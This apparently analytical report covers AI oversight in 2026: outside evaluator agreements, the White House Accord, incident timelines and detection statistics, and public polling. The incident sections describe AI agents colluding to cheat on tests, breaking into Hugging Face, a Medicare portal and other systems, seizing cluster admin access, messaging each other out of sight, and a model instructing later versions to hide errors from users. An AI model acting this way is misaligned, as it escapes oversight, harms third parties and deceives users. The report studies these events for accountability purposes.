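Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's published assessments can cover risks, incidents and safety practices.

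OpenAI's agreements of 16 November, which Mowshowitz sets out in detail, are much narrower.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Cannot see customer data or legally privileged material; access to model architecture needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
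| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second, broader assessment depends on further agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

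These agreements still go further than most earlier outside testing. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups evaluate early versions of its models before release, but mostly for what the models could do. The new assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's subject also matters because OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions during training for later versions of itself to hide errors from users, as The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports.

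Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in July. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo cannot get the logs, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

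The main objection is that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but its first assessment covers only one training run. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so the company may still come closer to meeting the pledge.

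Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October see the agreements as a retreat. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI said it fired the three for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their main point. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

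Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the September proposal, but six people cannot read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a small team "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. This summer Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before concluding that its models had hacked three organisations. At one minute per run, six people working full time would need almost ten weeks to read them all. Sampling would not help much, because if each hack had taken place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. The evaluators therefore have to rely on automated searches, some of which the company may have built.

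Hiring many more evaluators would be difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, says that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that the methods are still developing. Because there are so few, the same evaluator may work for competing companies. Anthropic restricts METR's access to model architecture for this reason, and METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic.

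### The White House Accord

OpenAI describes its agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on 29 September along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Accord is 308 words long and cannot be enforced in court. The signatories agreed to follow safety protocols, set up internal teams to monitor their progress, and accept independent assessments of their safety controls. They also agreed to give a board committee a role in oversight, according to the Associated Press.

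The companies' actions since signing vary widely. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outside evaluators, though both had promised this before they signed. Meta has updated its standards for training and releasing its most capable models, and points to changes in how its board works. Google says it already tests its models appropriately and is working with others on common norms. Nvidia and SpaceXAI did not respond when the Associated Press asked what they had done.

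It would be hard to score the companies on the Accord as Wang and colleagues scored them on the 2023 commitments. The 2023 text ran to three pages, and much of it was too vague for the two scorers to agree. The Accord is shorter and even less specific. An outsider could check whether a company has a board committee, but would struggle to show that the committee had failed to do its job.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warns that both internal teams and hired evaluators can come under undue pressure from the company. A government body that monitored the signatories could reduce this danger by asking evaluators whether they had the access they needed. When the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies, the White House did not directly answer. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it is already investigating several of the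 companies. A company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it might therefore face a penalty for the claim. A signatory that ignored the Accord but made no public claims about following it would risk little more than bad publicity.

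## What incidents show about oversight

Incidents are the closest thing to outcome evidence about AI oversight. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the break-in is a fact whatever the developer promised, and the dates show how long it took anyone to notice and tell the victim. Incidents are still a substitute for the outcome people fear most, a permanent loss of control. Nobody can wait for that to find out whether oversight worked, so smaller failures with similar causes have to serve as evidence.

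### Why counts alone mislead

Four counts of misbehavior by AI agents from this autumn range from 44 cases to tens of thousands. METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The security company Manifold listed 59 public cases by 30 October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged at least 80 cases in an internal investigation, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.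 These counts use different definitions and come from different searches, so they can all be right.

The number of incidents can rise as AI is used more, even if each agent behaves better. If Corvane's agents do ten times as many tasks and cause three times as many incidents, the rate of incidents per task falls by 70 per cent.

The number of reported incidents also rises when developers search more. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, in which one of its agents got into an Australian government website, when it went back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

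Disclosure has the same effect. Two entries in the OECD's automated monitor would not exist if OpenAI had been more secretive. *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) logs the company's own warning about the hacking abilities of its future models as a "hazard", and *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) covers a reorganisation.

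### The main cases of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in training left a message for other agents that it was not supposed to contact. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these findings were. They fixed what they had found and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were in contact again.

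Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat on a test of hacking skills, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI credited Hugging Face with having "detected and contained" the agent, in a post quoted by Common Dreams. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July over activity inside its own network, and OpenAI connected that activity to the intrusion the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

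The Medicare case moved much more slowly. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts released by the government, reports that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

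The government was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found the message the next afternoon. They took the portal offline on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute had no part in detecting the incident. It and the prime minister's office heard about it only on 19 September, and a ministerial aide suggested briefing the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised".

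On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its test runs for cases of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and by the next day had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. A misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

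The Meta and Google cases are harder to compare. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta disclosed that a model had accessed real organisations during a test. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta among the companies that reported such incidents months afterwards. The Ukrainian news site BZH.life reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. Anthropic's earliest break-in came a month before that, although BZH.life calls the Gemini case the first known of its kind.

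The table counts days from the first known unauthorised access to the victim's systems.

| Case | Who noticed first | Days until the developer detected it | Days until the developer told those affected | Harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, within 5 days | 8 | 9 or 10 | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and took credentials and limited private data | Wider monitoring, stricter isolation, faster shutdown rules, pauses in training |
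| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI, in a later review | At most 54 | 83 | Agent saw non-public statistics and file names; no evidence that it reached patient records | Portal taken offline; government taskforce and review |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Anthropic, in a later review | 85 to 114 for the earliest | 88 to 117 for the earliest; one still not reached on 30 July | Several hundred rows of data and some credentials taken; malicious software ran on 15 systems | Security tests halted; more monitoring and checks on contractors |
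| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established; public disclosure took months | Model accessed real organisations | Not established |
| Google | Not established | Not established | Not established | Model entered three companies' systems | Not established |

No regulator, safety institute or outside evaluator was the first to notice any of the three well-documented cases. Hugging Face was the only victim known to have caught an intrusion itself. In the Anthropic case, an automated defence at a public software registry removed a malicious package about an hour after a Claude model posted it, but nobody traced the package to Anthropic until Anthropic searched its own records.

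OpenAI's smaller incidents show that a company can find a problem quickly and still be slow to tell the public. On 16 September it disclosed six more. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that in one, a model used someone else's access key without permission on 15 May, and OpenAI discovered this ten days later. OpenAI took another 114 days to disclose it. In October it disclosed four more incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

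### Loss of control or a near miss

One reading of these cases is that developers lost control of their systems, and that outsiders or chance exposed the failure. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, said this month that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's account supports him on the facts. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents turned back to the company's internal network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

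The missed warnings also support this reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. If that is right, better security will not be enough, as researchers also told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

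The claim that outsiders and chance uncovered these incidents is only partly right. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm, which would probably have led the company to Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. But the alarm came six days after the attack ended. The Medicare and Anthropic cases were found only because the attack prompted both companies to search old records.

The other reading of these incidents is that harm was limited, disclosure followed and practice tightened, as in industries that learn from near misses. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report on the attack it suffered, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved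 somewhat cautiously. But according to California's complaint, the same attack involved about 17,600 hostile actions and took Hugging Face's security team two weeks to clean up.

Anthropic's review is the best evidence of learning, because one company's disclosure led a competitor to find its own failures within three days. OpenAI has widened its monitoring and added a rule that staff should pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a near miss in the strict sense from a few weeks earlier, when an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

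Limited harm is weaker evidence of control than it looks. The agents were mostly trying to get answers to test questions, so they had little use for the other things they could have taken or damaged. A company also cannot rely on agents to restrain themselves. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack because they judged it clearly unethical, but others had the same doubts and carried on after another agent told them to.

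Anthropic argues that its cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. That is fair for much of what they did, but Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that one target was real and continued its attack in all four runs. The newest of the three models stopped once it understood that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but concedes that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

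The two readings can both be true, since one is mainly about how the failures arose and the other about what followed. Mowshowitz holds both in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He credits OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build new safeguards and for describing the problem in detail, but thinks extra controls do not fix models that will disobey their instructions to finish a task.

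### What learning from near misses requires

Airlines became safer by studying close calls as well as crashes. For this to work, people have to be willing to report incidents, investigators have to be free to pursue any cause, and somebody has to make sure the fixes happen. The rate of similar failures then has to fall.

AI companies are weakest on the first of these. OpenAI asked the outside team to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The published report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, gives a slightly longer period that starts on 26 June. Both periods leave out the warnings in May and almost all of the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. The team could explain how the agents behaved, but the public has to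 rely on OpenAI to explain why its staff missed the signs.

METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and training data. A LessWrong commenter on the investigation went further, asking for the access and editorial independence that US air crash investigators have, and for legislation to require this after serious incidents.

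It is also too early to say whether the fixes work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But it had already used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on a new kind of failure would be.

Detection times could eventually show improvement, but recent ones make a company look faster than it is because they leave out incidents it has not yet found. Suppose Corvane has two incidents every month and always finds one after a month and the other after six. At the end of November, the average delay for May's incidents is three and a half months. For October's it is one month, because Corvane has not yet found the second one. Corvane appears to be finding incidents much faster, even though its speed has not changed.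 Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the incidents in Manifold's ledger, but this figure has a similar bias because the ledger cannot include incidents they have not yet disclosed.

### Estimating the incidents nobody saw

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many incidents have gone unnoticed if two detectors search independently.

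Suppose Corvane finds 60 incidents in a year, outsiders find 50, and 30 are common to both lists. The outsiders found 30 of Corvane's 60, or half. If they found half of all incidents, their 50 imply a total of

60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different incidents, which leaves 20 of the estimated 100 on neither list. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total has a margin of error of about ±16 from chance alone.

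That outsiders found half of Corvane's incidents is weak evidence that they found half of all incidents. The inference assumes that outsiders are no more likely to find an incident if Corvane found it too. In practice, both are more likely to notice an agent that crashes a server than one that quietly copies a file.

Suppose there were 150 incidents, 50 of them noisy and 100 quiet, and each of two detectors finds 80 per cent of the noisy ones and 10 per cent of the quiet ones. Each finds 50, with 33 in common. The formula gives a total of about 76, which implies that both detectors missed 9 incidents, when they actually missed 83. Tip-offs between the detectors also make the estimate too low, because they increase the overlap.

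Dependence between the lists can also push the estimate up. If Corvane watches only its own network and outsiders watch only theirs, few incidents will appear on both lists. With an overlap of 10, the same lists of 60 and 50 incidents would imply a total of 300. Poor disclosure also raises the estimate, because it makes it hard to tell when two reports describe the same event. IT Brew reports that only 12 per cent of the cases in Manifold's ledger revealed the exact model and version.

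The 2026 cases can't support a serious estimate. Of the four intrusions, at Hugging Face, Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached, the developers eventually found all four and the victims found one. The formula therefore gives a total of 4 × 1 / 1 = 4, which would mean that no intrusions were missed. But one shared case is far too few for a reliable estimate, and Hugging Face's discovery prompted the developers' reviews, so the two sets of findings were hardly independent.

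A company could roughly estimate how many incidents it misses by planting harmless fake ones without telling its monitoring team. If the team caught 30 of 40 planted incidents and also found 60 real ones, the estimated total of real incidents would be about 80. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to run such a test. For the estimate to be accurate, the planted incidents would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, but nobody knows what undetected incidents look like.

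### What databases and reporting rules cover

The OECD monitor relies on news reports, so the dates of its entries can mislead. Its entry on the Anthropic break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, but the break-ins happened between April and July. A trend in how dangerous agents are, if based on entry dates, would therefore partly reflect when journalists reported the incidents.

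Compulsory reporting is narrower than the public might expect. California's 15-day deadline applies to "critical safety incidents". Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies, and the Medicare breach probably doesn't. Reports go to the state, so the law would not have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some respects, since it includes serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. But it too mainly covers harm that has already happened, so both definitions largely exclude near misses.

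OpenAI's voluntary disclosure framework, published with the six incidents in September, covers more. Any employee can flag a case, and the company may publish before it has fixed the problem. According to emails that Information Age describes, OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. But OpenAI's senior safety staff decide what to investigate, and a publication deadline can't make anyone discover an incident sooner. In the Medicare case, discovery took up to 54 of the 83 days. OpenAI says there is no industry-wide standard.

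The larger gap is the lack of data needed to calculate incident rates. Aviation authorities can divide accidents by flights, but AI companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents carry out, how many of those involve internet access, or what share anyone monitors. OpenAI warned against treating its six reports as a measure of how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

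Anthropic's review is an exception. Six of its 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's, which would be one in 25 million, about a thousand times lower, if its 80 cases came from 2 billion runs. Anthropic counted only security tests in which a model could have reached the internet, where break-ins are far more likely than in ordinary training. The two companies also counted different kinds of event.

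Rates are more useful when one company measures the same behaviour in the same way over time. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's monitors found that GPT-5.6 Sol had written itself instructions to hide errors in 2.15 per cent of the summaries they checked during its training, compared with 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. As with Astra's other test results, this eightfold drop may reflect better behaviour or better concealment. An outsider could start to tell which by planting such instructions in both models' summaries and checking whether the monitors catch as many in Astra's as in Sol's.

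## What the public believes and knows about AI oversight

Most Americans worry about AI, want more regulation of it, and doubt that government or companies will manage it well. A person can hold all three attitudes without knowing anything about existing oversight. Pollsters ask much less often what people know about that oversight, although this knowledge bears most directly on whether public perception differs from reality.

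### Worry about AI

In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Worry had been growing long before the summer's break-ins. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June and found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

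Unfamiliarity explains only some of the public's concern about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, half of those who said they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew "hardly anything". Frequent users of AI, however, are less anxious. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 26 per cent of them are more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58 per cent of people who rarely or never use AI.

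Two similar polls, taken before and after the break-ins, can't show whether opinion on the pace of AI development changed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of 5,119 adults told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults gave a similar answer in late September to AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer. Pew's figure rises to 75 per cent if the unsure are left out.

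Polls that ask about "AI" in general also reveal little about people's views of frontier models. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). If he and someone afraid of a rogue model both say AI is developing too fast, a pollster counts them together. Navigator Research's list of concerns has the same problem because one option combines scams, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. That option ranked first, with 44 per cent naming it among their two main concerns.

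### The wish for more regulation

The share of Americans who say the government regulates AI too little ranges from 45 to 74 per cent, depending partly on how the pollster asks. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. A poll of 2,585 registered voters for The Center Square, a news service, reported results for the same three answers. Quinnipiac University reported only whether people thought the government was doing enough.

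| Poll | Too little | About right, or enough | Too much | No opinion or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 74% | 13% | Not reported | 13% |
| The Center Square, June 2026 | 45% | 23% | 13% | 19% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 68% | 22% | 8% | 1% |

Much of the difference between the last two polls comes from people without an opinion. If both polls had counted only people who chose one of the three answers, 69 per cent in one and 56 per cent in the other would have said "too little", and the gap would have been about 14 points instead of 23. Registered voters may also differ from adults in general.

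Changes in answers to the same question are more informative, but they are small. Annenberg had asked mostly the same people in February and March, when 65 per cent said "too little". The increase to 68 per cent is within the margin of error, and almost all the second-round interviews took place before the Hugging Face break-in became public. In Navigator Research's early October poll, 66 per cent wanted more regulation, up from 60 per cent in December 2025. The incidents may have contributed to that rise, but Quinnipiac's figure had risen at about the same speed before the break-in, by five points in the 11 months to March.

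The incidents may have done more to make AI a priority. Navigator Research asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December to 11 per cent in August, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. Most of the rise came after August, so the companies' September warnings or the election campaign could explain it just as well as the July break-in. Far more people still chose inflation in October, at 61 per cent. A politician could reasonably conclude that voters want AI regulation but that few will base their vote on it.

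Support is highest when a question mentions no drawbacks. In June, 89 per cent of 1,690 adults supported making companies disclose safety tests of their most powerful systems, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The same share backed independent review before release, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk". That wording assumes somebody has already established the risk, which is the main difficulty in practice.

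In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 per cent preferred speed. The question described the slowdown only vaguely, and a more specific drawback might reduce support more. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that Americans tend to want AI slowed but not stopped, and that most also think the US must develop it faster than China. These wishes may conflict, and the published summary does not show which one respondents would give up.

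The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) comes closer to testing considered opinion, because it gave 1,202 adults background information and arguments on both sides before asking for their views. Between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments for regulation convincing, and between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against convincing. For any pair of opposing arguments, at least 36 per cent must therefore have found both convincing (77 + 59 − 100). Many supporters of regulation evidently see some merit in the case against it.

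Sponsors can also choose words that make a proposal more appealing. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June about a "formal review process" for AI models. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans supported it. The phrase sounds routine, although such a review could keep a product off the market for months. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74 per cent of voters wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Support for an agency was lower when Navigator Research offered alternatives. Asked to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 33 per cent of people chose a new federal agency.

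### Trust in government and companies

Americans want the government to do more about AI, but most doubt it can do this well. In Pew's February survey, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. CBS News also found in June that most people doubted government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately.

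Democrats are now more sceptical of the government's ability than Republicans are, a reversal of the earlier pattern, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The change of president probably explains some of the reversal, though the Trump administration has also moved federal policy away from oversight. But in the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of it.

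People who distrust the government may still prefer it to AI companies. Verasight found that 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say in disputes over AI safety, while 15 per cent wanted AI companies to have it. Only 9 per cent thought that companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, and 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Many people would therefore be sympathetic to Von Thun's suspicion of a "safety cartel".

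When Navigator Research asked who should "regulate" AI, 48 per cent of respondents chose independent experts, more than any other option. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 per cent, and 17 per cent trusted none of the options. Because the question used the word "regulate", respondents may have imagined experts who could order a company to stop, which METR's staff at Anthropic cannot do.

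AI experts share many of the public's doubts. In 2024 Pew asked more than 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts the same questions. It found the experts mainly through AI conferences.

| Answer in Pew's 2024 surveys | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
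| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 58% | 56% |

The experts were far less worried about AI than the public but only slightly more trusting of those in charge of it, so ignorance of the technology probably doesn't explain the public's distrust. But Pew chose these experts for their work on AI, and few of them would have known much about how governments regulate it. They also answered before the present administration took office and before this year's incidents.

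### Knowledge of the rules that exist

The broadest evidence on what people know comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025). It reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Across these countries, 83 per cent of people were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country.

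Someone in the other 17 per cent could have answered yes after hearing only of a rule against deepfakes, without knowing who tests frontier models. Knowledge of frontier oversight was therefore probably even rarer. It may have spread since the survey, which came before California's law, before the EU AI Office's new powers, and before this year's incidents put AI regulation in the news.

Asking about a law by name can produce a different result. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports on a Forsa poll of 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, which represents technical inspection companies. The remaining 28 per cent is well above the under 17 per cent of Germans in the Melbourne study who knew of any AI rule. The polls were taken at different times, which may explain some of the gap, but hearing a law's name can also remind people of it or lead them to pretend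 they know it. In an American experiment from the 1970s, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that researchers had made up.

Some people also judge AI regulation without knowing much about AI. In Annenberg's summer poll, 19 per cent of those who had not used AI in the past month said they had heard nothing at all about it. Only 2 per cent of the same group were unsure or declined to answer when asked whether the government had regulated AI too little or too much, so at least 17 per cent gave an opinion on its regulation despite saying they had heard nothing about AI.

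People who know little about oversight don't necessarily misjudge how much of it there is. Few airline passengers could describe how a regulator certifies an aircraft, but most assume correctly that one does. People who know of no AI law may conclude that there is none, and would then probably underrate existing oversight. They may instead assume that somebody must be taking care of it, and might then overrate it.

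The Melbourne study suggests that many people consider AI safeguards adequate, and many others inadequate, without knowing of any rule. The researchers asked whether people agreed with four statements, including that "there is adequate regulation of AI" and that current law helps make its use safe. In the combined answers, 43 per cent agreed, 38 per cent disagreed and 19 per cent were neutral. Only 17 per cent knew of a rule. Even if all of them agreed, at least 26 per cent must have considered the safeguards adequate without knowing of one. By the same reasoning, at least 21 per cent considered them inadequate without knowing of one. These figures are approximate, partly because one statement was about feeling comfortable with the safeguards, and people may have had a company's own precautions in mind.

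### Countries with more and less regulation

If people judged safeguards by the law, countries with stricter AI rules should have more satisfied publics. The Melbourne study shows no such pattern.

| Country | Main AI rules at the time of the survey | Aware of any | Safeguards adequate | Safeguards inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Binding rules on public generative AI services | 49% | 69% | 14% |
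| India | No dedicated AI law | 27–49% | 73% | 14% |
| Norway | No dedicated AI law | 32% | 51% | 35% |
| Singapore | Mainly voluntary guidelines | 24% | 52% | 25% |
| Latvia | EU AI Act, not yet applied | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Czech Republic | EU AI Act, not yet applied | 5% | 36% | 39% |
| Germany | EU AI Act, not yet applied | Under 17% | 33% | 45% |
| United States | State laws and a presidential order | Under 17% | 29% | 54% |

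The Czech Republic, Germany and Latvia were under the same EU law, but their citizens differed widely in whether they knew of any rules and whether they were satisfied. Norwegians were more likely to know of AI rules than people in any of those countries, although Norway had no AI law of its own. Its government had an AI strategy, which could count as a policy.

Trust in government matches the answers much more closely. In six of the study's countries (China, India, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), most people trust the government to develop and use AI in the public interest. The share calling the safeguards adequate ranged from 51 to 73 per cent in these countries, and from 23 to 47 per cent in the 13 countries, including the United States, where at least half the public lacks that trust. People seem to judge oversight largely by whether they trust the government.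 The comparison may exaggerate the link, because someone who tends to agree with survey statements, or is reluctant to criticise the government, would answer both questions favourably.

That tendency to agree appears elsewhere in the study. Majorities endorsed all five proposed ways to regulate AI, from international law (76 per cent) to a dedicated regulator (64 per cent). Regulation by the industry itself got 65 per cent, so supporters of self-regulation and supporters of outside regulation could both cite the survey.

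Although the EU already has an AI law, most people in a 2025 YouGov survey of seven EU countries put effective regulation ahead of encouraging AI's development, as Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz (2025) report in *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations*. In Britain, which has no general AI law, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in late 2024 that 72 per cent of people would be more comfortable with AI if it were governed by laws and regulations, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier.

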